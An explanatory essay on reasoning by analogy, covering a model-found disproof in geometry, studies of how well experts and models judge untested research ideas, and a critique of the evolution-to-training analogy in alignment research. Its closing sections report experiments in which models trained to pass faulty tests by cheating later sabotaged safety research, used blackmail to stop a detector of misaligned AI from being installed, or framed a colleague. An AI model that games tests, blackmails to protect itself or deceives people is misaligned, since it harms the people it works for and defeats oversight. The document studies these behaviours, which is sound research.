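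The tools came from algebraic number theory, which studies how numbers factorise in systems larger than the whole numbers. To see the connection, write the point $(a, b)$ as the complex number $a + bi$, where $i^2 = -1$. Two points are 1 unit apart if their difference has size 1. Factorising a prime gives such a difference:

$5 = (2 + i)(2 - i)$, and $\frac{2 + i}{2 - i} = \frac{3 + 4i}{5}$

The result has size 1 because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Other primes, such as 13 and 17, factorise in the same way and give more steps of length 1.

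| Primes used | Spacing of the grid | Steps of length 1 from each point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 12 |
| 5 and 13 | 1/65 | 36 |
| 5, 13 and 17 | 1/1105 | 108 |

The gain from a grid is slight because each new prime triples the number of steps but also makes the grid finer, so the grid needs many more points before the steps fit inside it.

The model kept the idea of factorising but changed the number system. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified version of the proof that nine mathematicians checked. The proof uses larger systems, called number fields, in which each number has $f$ complex coordinates instead of one. A single prime can split into many factors in these fields, which gives a huge number of steps without ever finer spacing. The proof uses fields in which a number that has size 1 in one coordinate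 has size 1 in all of them, so a step never moves a point far in any direction. It then takes the points inside a bounded region and projects them onto the plane by keeping one coordinate.

The number of points is then at most $A^f$, and twice the number of pairs is at least $B^f$, where $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $f$. If $B$ is larger than $A$, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to the power

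$\frac{\ln B}{\ln A} > 1$

This power stays the same however large $f$ becomes, so disproving the conjecture only requires fields with ever larger $f$ and fixed $A$ and $B$. Number theorists already knew how to construct such fields.

This analogy is much closer than the one between cells and consumers. Erdős's grid is the simplest case of the new construction, with a single coordinate. Saying that two points are a distance of 1 apart is the same as saying that a number has size 1, so geometry had no separate mechanism that could have broken the analogy. As in the step from rectangles to boxes, the reason behind the first result also proves the second.

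This case can be used to support both the ability view and the retrieval view. According to Alon and colleagues, mathematicians had already used the same families of fields to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions, so the pieces were in the literature. But most experts believed the conjecture, and nobody had written down an answer for the model to copy. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the best arrangements might involve equations of enormous degree, and raised the possibility that this was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". The case fits the testing view most easily, because the proof is correct wherever the idea came from.

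That also makes selection less of a worry than in the biomedical trials. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and its announcement covers this one. A valid proof stays valid however many failures came before it, whereas a benchmark score picked from many attempts may owe a lot to luck. The failures matter only for estimating how often a transfer like this succeeds, which would require the results on the rest of the collection.

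## Can weak analogies be spotted before they are tested?

A failed attempt at one of Erdős's problems wastes little more than the time it takes to check a proof. In most fields, a failed attempt wastes more. A language model can write a cross-field proposal for a couple of cents, but a laboratory may need months to test it. Somebody has to choose which proposals to test from written descriptions alone, and the usefulness of a large supply depends on how well they choose.

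Most studies of how people judge ideas before testing look at research ideas in general, only some of which are analogies. These studies are still relevant. A reviewer who can't tell which ordinary ideas will work is unlikely to do better with analogies between distant fields, because fewer people know both fields.

### The same ideas on paper and in practice

The most direct way to test how well experts judge untested ideas is to have experts rate the ideas, then carry the ideas out and have experts rate the results. A team at Stanford did this in two stages.

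The first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each proposed one new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as reducing bias or improving mathematics. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics, and a model rewrote all the ideas in one style so that the wording wouldn't reveal the author. Another pool of 79 experts then wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from people. They rated the AI ideas as more novel on average, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

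The researchers also had to screen the program's ideas. It generated 4,000 per topic, and only about 5% were left after they removed near-duplicates. A model then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them two at a time. When the researchers tested this method on pairs of conference papers, one accepted and one rejected, the model picked the accepted paper 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One of the researchers also chose 49 ideas by hand from the same pool, and only 17 of them were among the 49 the model chose.

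In the second stage, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas, assigned at random within each person's preferred topics. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the data set, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

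| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but when each idea is counted once, those final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, but it does show that the AI ideas' lead on paper didn't predict how they would turn out.

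Scores on paper also predicted the later scores of individual ideas poorly, with mostly weak correlations. For excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative, so the ideas reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to get lower excitement scores later. With only 24 AI ideas, I wouldn't put much weight on the negative sign, but these results give no evidence that excitement is a good reason to test an idea.

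The written reviews help explain the fall. Before seeing results, many reviewers assumed that the method would work. One of the AI ideas, Conceptual Pivot Prompting, was to reduce social bias in a model's answers by reframing questions through analogies. A reviewer called its prospects "pretty hard to predict" and said it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once reviewers had results, they judged those and also began to notice missing comparisons with existing methods, unusual measures of success and high computing costs.

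Only some of those weaknesses took an experiment to find. The size of an improvement had to be measured, but a reviewer could have asked at the start which existing methods the new one would have to beat.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the AI ideas. Six of them called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the people carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. A bigger limitation is that every idea was about prompting and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model.

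### Polished proposals and unsteady ratings

A study of newer models found a similar gap between how well proposals read and how likely they seemed to work. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 11 reviewers assessed 96 proposals from six models and 96 research papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the papers on presentation, 75 to 62.5, but 9 points lower on expected success.

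Nobody carried out these proposals, so "expected success" is itself an untested judgment. The reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals as coming from AI (they suspected the same of 39% of the papers), so any prejudice against AI could have lowered the scores.

The gap in expected success between proposals and papers was widest, at 26 points, among those with no counterpart in the other group. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on reviewers' ability to judge unusual ideas, which is in doubt. The experts who compared biomedical proposals for Shen and colleagues hardly agreed on whether those based on far analogies were reasonable.

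An expert may also rate the same idea differently at different times. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate two sets of ideas, typically about three weeks apart. Each person's two sets shared one human-written idea, and they weren't told it would appear twice. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a scale of 0 to 10, which could be chance, but individual scores changed much more. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score both times.

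With this much noise, one person's score for an idea has to change by about 4.4 points before we can be confident that the person's opinion has changed. Averaging helps. If $n$ people rate the idea and their errors are independent, the threshold for a change in the average is

$4.4/\sqrt{n}$

or 2.2 points for four people and 1.1 for sixteen. This allows only for people's inconsistency with themselves, so disagreement between different reviewers would come on top. A proposal that scores 7 from one expert and a rival that scores 5 from another are, for practical purposes, tied.

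The noise also makes it harder to train a model to choose ideas. Zhang and colleagues adjusted a model's scoring to match the first round of ratings, then used it to pick ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement in the new picks disappeared once the researchers allowed for the rise in the repeated idea's score. The relative importance people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity hardly changed, so they seem to have known what they wanted but had trouble measuring it.

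Inconsistent ratings can't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell in the Stanford study, because the human ideas also got new reviewers and their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed.

### A filter that lets most things through

Models produce the surplus of proposals, so it would help if they could also screen them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A model extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper and left out the results. The researchers labelled 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores, excluding papers with middling scores or too much disagreement among reviewers. "Sound" here means that the experiments could properly test the hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

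With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the unsound ones. When instructed to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they passed only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones.

The conference's reviewers had seen each paper's results, which might have influenced their scores. To check, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still passed 65% of the proposals that these experts considered unsound.

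The consequences depend on how many proposals are sound to begin with. Suppose a model writes 100 proposals and 10 are sound. With the ordinary prompt, about 67 of the 90 unsound proposals would pass. Even if all 10 sound ones also passed, only about 13% of those that passed would be sound. The table uses the measured rates for both sound and unsound proposals. The figure of 10 is an assumption, and the error rates come from machine-learning proposals, few of which were analogies between distant fields.

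| Filter | Sound proposals passed (of 10) | Unsound proposals passed (of 90) | Share of passed proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 9 | 67 | 12% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 4 | 18 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 7 | 32 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 7 | 25 | 21% |

A general rule lies behind the last column. Passing a filter multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by

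$\frac{\text{share of sound proposals that pass}}{\text{share of unsound proposals that pass}}$

This ratio is 9 for a test that passes 90% of correct ideas and 10% of wrong ones. For the average model, it is about 1.2 with the ordinary prompt and 1.8 with the strict one, so a model's approval is very weak evidence that an idea is correct.

A weak filter can still be worth using. Someone with thousands of proposals and enough money for ten tests would find about one sound proposal by choosing at random, and nearly two by choosing from those that passed the strict prompt. Losing sound proposals to the filter hardly matters when there are plenty more, but it matters a great deal when a problem has only one or two good analogies, because the strict prompt would probably reject those.

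Rewording the prompt mostly changed how readily the models approved proposals. GPT-5.4 passed 75% of the sound proposals with the ordinary prompt and none with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and judged better overall when told to be strict. A system that looked up related research still passed 66% of the unsound proposals in its most balanced setting.

The models were much better at catching gross errors. When the researchers altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A model may therefore help reject the worst proposals, even if its approval is weak evidence that the rest are sound.

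### Picking the right source

The studies above evaluate whether an idea is good. Researchers can also test whether a person or model can tell a suitable source for an analogy from an unsuitable one. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, gave 199 business students and several models two stories and then one of two problems.

The first story was the tumour puzzle and its solution of converging beams. In the second, dolphins push shipwrecked sailors in all directions, but only those pushed towards land survive, and they report that dolphins pushed them to safety.

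One problem was about a factory that needs more supplies than either the roads or the railways can carry. As in the tumour puzzle, the answer is to split the load and bring it in by several routes. The other was about a voluntary training course. Employees who finished it became 23% more productive, but when the company made everyone take it, productivity fell by 8%. The trial had the same flaw as the dolphin story, because the employees who disliked the course had dropped out.

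The researchers measured precision, the share of stories people claimed to have used that were the right ones, and recall, the share of right stories that people claimed to have used. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the exact figures for people and GPT-4 after a hint that one of the stories could help.

| | Precision | Recall |
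|---|---|---|
| People, tumour story | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| People, dolphin story | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, tumour story | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, dolphin story | 0.50 | 1.00 |

GPT-4's perfect recall is less impressive than it looks, because a program that ignored the problem and always named both stories would also get a recall of 1.00, with a precision of 0.50. In 30 runs with the hint, GPT-4's answers listed the tumour story as used 29 times and the dolphin story all 30 times. Without the hint, they never listed either. As with the models judging soundness, its answers depended far more on the prompt than on the merits of the analogy.

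GPT-4 usually solved the problem after the hint, so its answers were better than its explanations of where they came from. People named the right story 30 times and the wrong one 12 times, so their choice is evidence of which story was right, but they failed to name the right one about two-thirds of the time.

The 2026 version added seven other models. After a hint, the precision of models that reason at length before answering rose as high as about 0.9, but their mistakes were harder to spot. GPT-4 had once suggested underwater drones for the factory because the other story involved dolphins, a mistake most managers would notice. The reasoning models more often built a coherent argument on the wrong causes. For example, they inferred from the divided beam that each department should have its own training course, because one size doesn't fit all. This sounds sensible, but it doesn't explain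 why the trial had gone so well.

Sen and colleagues suggest that models should propose analogies and people should choose among them. That is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test it, since nobody had to judge a model's analogies. The Stanford reviewers did judge a model's ideas, and they preferred ones that later lost their advantage. The business study also used only two stories and two problems, and its models are now old.

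### The habit of building bridges

If weak proposals had a recognisable style, readers could use it to spot them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared human and model ideas in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier works it had probably built on. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified all the human and AI ideas by the gap they were meant to fill and the kind of method they used.

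Only 12% of the human ideas started from the complaint that separate lines of work needed connecting, compared with 47% to 64% of the nine models' ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas. People more often replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two things that others had treated as one. Letting a model reason for longer increased the share of ideas that started from a need to connect separate work, from 50% to 71% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

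The instructions asked models to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages connecting ideas, although other wordings produced the same pattern. Also, only the human ideas had passed peer review, so the comparison can't show that connecting ideas are worse. Some are good, such as Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

When a scientist who rarely proposes links between fields does propose one, she has presumably noticed something. Readers should infer less from an enthusiastic proposal by a model that proposes links about half the time, because it may do so whether or not the fields have anything relevant in common.

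Precise writing doesn't reliably show that an analogy is sound either. On a scale of 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identified the obstacle it would remove, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 and the human papers scored 2.56. Claude's ideas also contained less boilerplate, but it still proposed connections far more often than people did.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Models can very easily produce analogies that are fluent, novel and detailed, so these qualities are poor reasons to spend money on a test. Some other features of a written analogy are more informative and take only minutes or hours to check. The examples here come from analogies whose strengths and weaknesses are already fairly clear.

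| What to look for | A cheap check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A relation behind every pairing | Write the relation out for both fields, without the borrowed vocabulary | A drug and a contaminant both spread from a fixed source |
| The same relation in the target | Look it up in the target field's own literature | Nothing in a DNA chain corresponds to the stage of a chess game |
| A conclusion that needs the analogy | Ask for a solution without mentioning the source | Mixture models suit cells whether or not anyone thinks of consumers |
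| Possible quantities | Do a rough calculation | A backpack that condenses a litre of water must shed 2.4 million joules |
| A preference for this source | Ask the model to defend an unsuitable source | GPT-4 claimed to have used both stories |
| A way to be wrong | Name a result that would count against the analogy | Doubling a drug's release rate more than doubles its concentration at the implant |

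The fifth check, asking the model to argue for a different analogy, seems underused. If a model argues just as persuasively that the immune system resembles a postal service as that it resembles a security system, its argument for the security system is little evidence for that analogy. The check takes only one more request and doesn't require expertise in either field.

An idea that fails a check may still be good. A mixture model that doesn't need the analogy with consumers may still be an excellent way to describe cells, but it should be judged as a statistical method, without counting the resemblance between cells and consumers in its favor.

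Other questions need measurements from the target domain. A reader can learn from textbooks that tissue has blood vessels and that some cells pull drugs in, but not how much of a particular drug leaves by each route. Measurements are also needed to tell whether a borrowed method works better than the existing one, or whether an unlisted cause outweighs the ones that match. The Stanford reviewers had to guess the answers to these questions.

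An experiment can still start small. If the proposal is a program, a researcher can compare it with a simple alternative on one existing data set before building anything larger. If the proposal is a claim about causes, the first experiment should be the one most likely to prove it wrong.

No study seems to have measured how well these checks predict which analogies will hold up when tested. To find out, researchers would have to score analogies in advance and then test all of them, including the ones that failed the checks. Even good checks would let some false analogies through. The analogy between sound and light, which led physicists to believe that light travels through an ether, would probably have passed most of these checks.

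## Evolution and neural network training: an alignment analogy examined

The checks that help with a model's proposals also apply to analogies made by people. One of the most influential comes from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It compares training a neural network to biological evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet people want many other things and use contraception. By analogy, a company that rewards an AI system for being helpful may end up with a system that pursues a different goal.

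The alignment concern is mainly about AI systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can settle it by studying those systems. This makes it tempting to rely on evidence from evolution instead.

### From an illustration to a prediction

Developers train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in whatever direction improves its score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what happens if the trained network also searches for things, such as plans, that score well by its own standard. They call the standard that programmers specify for training the base objective and the network's own standard the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever training happened to produce, and it only has to agree with the base objective in the situations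 that came up in training.

Their simplest example is a maze in which every door is red and an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward, so the rewards don't show which one training has produced. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the second agent would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

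Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an example from another domain. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well they pass on their genes through their own offspring and their relatives'. It produced plants, which follow built-in rules, and people, who make plans. Few people plan to maximise the number of copies of their genes, and some decide not to have children. Earlier discussions of humans and evolution had produced a similar idea, called "optimization daemons". In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but add that they did not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny.

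Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the analogy to support a stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Lawfare describes their argument, people crave ice cream and Doritos even though evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, and an AI system trained to be helpful and honest could likewise develop strange goals. The economist Robin Hanson, in the Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book as arguing that we can infer little from how a mind evolved or was trained about what it will want in other circumstances.

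So people have used the same comparison to support at least three conclusions:

- Possibility: training can produce a system whose goals differ from what was rewarded.
- Unpredictability: training tells us little about what a system will want elsewhere, so its goals will probably differ from the intended ones.
- A sharp left turn: AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and general, and the methods that kept them aligned will stop working.

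### Pairing the parts

| Evolution (source) | Neural networks (target) | Shared relation | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Favours changes that raise a score | Broadly, though selection waits for random variation and gradient descent calculates a change for every weight |
| Genome | Weights | Stores the results and shapes behaviour | Partly, because a genome builds a brain that still has to learn |
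| Lifetime learning | Training | Turns experience into knowledge and preferences | Yes, but this pairing conflicts with the two above |
| Fitness | Reward | Sets what the process favours | Partly, because developers choose the reward and can change it |

The conflict in the third row is easy to miss. In Gentner's theory, each part of the source usually corresponds to one part of the target. If evolution corresponds to training, the genome corresponds to the weights, and a human lifetime corresponds to what a network does after training. If lifetime learning corresponds to training, the connections in the brain correspond to the weights, the genome is more like the choices developers make before training, such as the network's design, and pleasure and pain are the closest thing to reward. Each mapping is consistent by itself, but switching between them can make the analogy look better than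 it is.

### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that the mapping from evolution to training is wrong. He points out that evolution works on two levels. Animals learn throughout their lives, and nearly all of that learning disappears when they die. Evolution then slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation. A brain that makes two updates per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step evolution takes.

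Evolution can therefore adjust only the brain's starting point, its learning rules and the things it finds rewarding, not what the brain has learned. None of these refers to genetic fitness. If someone learns to prefer playing chess to having children, evolution can't change that preference. Gradient descent directly changes what a network has learned at every step, which is much closer to what happens in a brain during a lifetime.

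Pope also disputes the usual account of what went wrong with people, in which evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" them in the modern one, where their behaviour stopped serving its purpose. But a person born today did all of their learning in the modern world. The AI equivalent would be to train two networks from scratch on different data and find that they behave differently. This expected difference doesn't show that a single trained network will pursue the wrong thing in a new situation.

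Pope gives a similar explanation for the sudden growth in human abilities. Once people had culture, each generation could pass on some of what it had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, that would amount to about 120,000 updates per generation, compared with evolution's one. AI developers have no comparable gain available, because they already put most of their computing power into training a single large model instead of millions of short-lived ones. He thinks AI could still advance very fast, for example if AI systems do AI research, but for reasons that human evolution doesn't illustrate.

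In Bartha's terms, Pope has found a known difference that breaks the connection between source and target. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which uses the analogy loosely, lists the same difference as a confounding factor: evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn values. A more recent forum post, *The evolution argument sucks*, goes further and argues that a genome probably cannot specify an adult who will reliably want something as abstract as genetic fitness in any environment. Evolution's failure to produce such an adult is therefore very weak evidence about a process that adjusts the "brain" itself. That failure would be a fair warning to someone who tried to control an AI system's goals only by choosing its architecture and learning settings, but nobody is trying to do that.

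One of Pope's arguments is less convincing. According to a reader's summary of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that evolution couldn't punish a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas researchers can punish an AI system for misbehaving. But researchers can only punish misbehavior that occurs in training and that they notice. The worry is that an AI system will first meet its equivalent of ice cream after training.

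### The replies

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He objected that ignoring every past case whose mechanism we understand and which doesn't directly apply to AI would mean throwing out most arguments from past cases. He also argued that we would surely worry less about AI if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He concluded that what really happened must therefore count as evidence too.

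Pope's answer to Mowshowitz is that an observation is only evidence for a general tendency if it would have been less likely without that tendency. He was discussing the sharp left turn, but the same reasoning works for goals. Let $G$ be the claim that processes of this sort generally produce goals other than the ones they select for, and $D$ the observation that people don't aim at genetic fitness. Then

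$\frac{P(G|D)}{P(\text{not } G|D)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(D|G)}{P(D|\text{not } G)}$

The table uses made-up numbers, starting from a 50% probability of $G$ and assuming that $P(D|G)$ is 0.95.

| Chance of $D$ without $G$ | $P(G)$ given that people don't aim at fitness | $P(G)$ if people had aimed at fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (evolution's two levels make $D$ likely anyway) | 51% | 33% |
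| 0.3 (they don't) | 76% | 7% |

In the first row, Mowshowitz is right that his imaginary world should change our minds, and Pope is still right that the real one provides almost no evidence. An expected observation can be weak evidence even when its opposite would have been strong evidence. The strength of the evidence here depends on how likely evolution's two-level process was to produce people like us even if $G$ is false. Pope's account of the mechanism is a good reason to think it was very likely.

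Mowshowitz's better point is that if people's goals depend on what they learn from and the conditions they learn under, an AI system's goals presumably do too, and developers keep changing the training data and conditions. Pope agrees that alignment depends on these things, and would say that we should therefore study them instead of evolution.

Other defenders have changed the argument. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* says the real argument is that adjusting a complicated system until it scores well doesn't reveal how it scores well, so we can't infer much about its behaviour elsewhere without studying it further. Evolution is just one example of this and not part of the argument itself. This seems right, but the maze with red doors illustrates the same point without any biology.

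*A lens on the sharp left turn* summarises Steven Byrnes's suggested repair to the analogy, which replaces evolution with an intelligent designer called "Ev" who sets up humanity's initial conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years. This version fits an AI system that keeps learning long after anyone has stopped checking it, but it fits less well when developers can test a model throughout training and stop when they like.

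In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell disputes the analogy's account of evolution. He argues that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's standard because it greatly increased our numbers. If intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, he says, we should find signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out, or the ruins of cities built by early pachyderms. Another commenter on the critical post is probably fairest in saying that people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as success depends on the standard, and the analogy doesn't provide one for AI.

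### Dogs, children and networks

One easy way to check an analogy is to see whether a different source would support a different conclusion. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, does this with dogs. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and what environment they live in, much as developers choose the rewards and the training data. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, which by analogy is somewhat reassuring about AI.

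| Source | Who or what sets the rewards | What the process changes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The environment | Genomes |
| Selective breeding | Breeders | Genomes |
| Human learning | Mostly fixed by the genome | Connections in a brain |
| *Training a network (the target)* | Developers | Weights |

Breeding is the best match in the second column and human learning in the third, so natural selection is the best match in neither. The third column matters because a brain or a network can hold a concept such as "what my owner would want", and a genome apparently can't. However, as the post acknowledges, a network that understands what its developers want may not be motivated to act on it.

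The analogy to dogs doesn't settle the question either, since the post imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with better owners. But basing the analogy on dogs instead of natural selection turns an alarming prediction into a mildly hopeful one, so much of the alarm came from the original choice of analogy.

Of the three conclusions, only the claim of possibility clearly survives Pope's objection. Evolution did produce creatures with goals other than genetic fitness, and even *The evolution argument sucks* accepts that. But an outcome can be possible and still have almost any probability. Once we know how evolution's two levels worked, neither unpredictability nor a sharp left turn follows from the human case, though both could still be true for other reasons.

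### Coins and mazes

Researchers no longer need the analogy with evolution to show that training can produce unintended goals. In 2022 two groups published studies of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Both used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it does more of whatever earned a reward. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes the best-known example, from Langosco and colleagues. An agent trained on a video game in which a coin always sat at the end of the level kept running to the end after the researchers moved the coin elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises that this can happen even when the reward in training was correct.

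The coin experiment avoids Pope's complaint about separate training runs because it tests one trained agent in a new environment. It puts the thought experiment about the maze with red doors into practice.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) then asked whether such goals can be predicted. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most agents again on a different object. They next put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not determined what an agent should do when offered, for example, a blue cross and a red ring.

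The agents could have behaved erratically, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance that the agent would choose object $A$ over object $B$ as

$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second, and if the two target objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the new feature less.

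This is direct evidence against unpredictability, at least for small agents in mazes. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted the agents' choices from their training history, including for types of training it had not been fitted to. But the agents' early preferences persisted, which suggests that a final round of safety training may not replace what a system learned before.

### Rewards and language models

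Language models have a wide range of behaviours before reinforcement learning starts, so rewards may select among these instead of creating new ones. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same apart from the label, so the model could still answer those labelled B, but training had led it to respond as Alice, who refuses them.

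Their mathematical model also allows a more exact comparison with evolution. Suppose character $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the model's answers and earns an average reward $r_i$, and that $\bar{r}$ is the average over all the characters. Each share depends on an adjustable number $\eta_i$, with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. Gradient descent on these numbers and the simplest textbook equation for natural selection then give similar rules:

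| Process | Rate of change of $\eta_i$ | Two characters with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $w_i(r_i - \bar{r})$ | The more common one pulls further ahead |
| Natural selection | $r_i - \bar{r}$ | Their ratio stays the same |

Evolution and gradient descent both eliminate characters that do worse than the best one. They differ when two characters do equally well in training, which happens when the intended goal and another goal earn the same reward. In this simplified model, gradient descent then favours whichever character was more common at the start, so a network's state before reinforcement learning matters more than the analogy with selection suggests.

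Barzdukas and colleagues planted Alice and Bob deliberately and present the experiment as an existence proof. More natural evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, though nobody had rewarded them for either.

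In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then put it in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than models trained on a repaired version of the problems.

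Adding a short instruction during training largely prevented this. It told the model that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that never had. (Another group's replication, with different models, found no measurable benefit from such instructions.)

The researchers also tried to teach the same idea beforehand, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that hadn't seen the documents. On a combined measure of misalignment, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

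Nobody could have worked this out from the analogy. Cheating earned the reward with or without the instruction, yet the instruction changed how the models behaved elsewhere. This is probably because a language model has already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and the instruction weakens that association. Evolution has no counterpart to the instruction, because a genome can't be told what a selection pressure means.

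### What the experiments can't yet reach

The reward-hacking experiments test something slightly different from the original claim. Evolution is supposed to illustrate how a correct reward produces the wrong goal, as in the game with the coin. In Jose and Stastny's problems, the reward was wrong because cheating earned it. Their results show that reinforcement learning can change behaviour far outside the training task, and that the change depends on what the model already associates with the rewarded behaviour.

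All of these experiments also measure behaviour, whereas Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. They warned that a system can act as if it had a goal without doing any such search. A model that frames a colleague in a test may have a lasting aim, or it may be continuing the kind of story in which a cheat does that. The difference would matter a great deal if the model later had more power and time.

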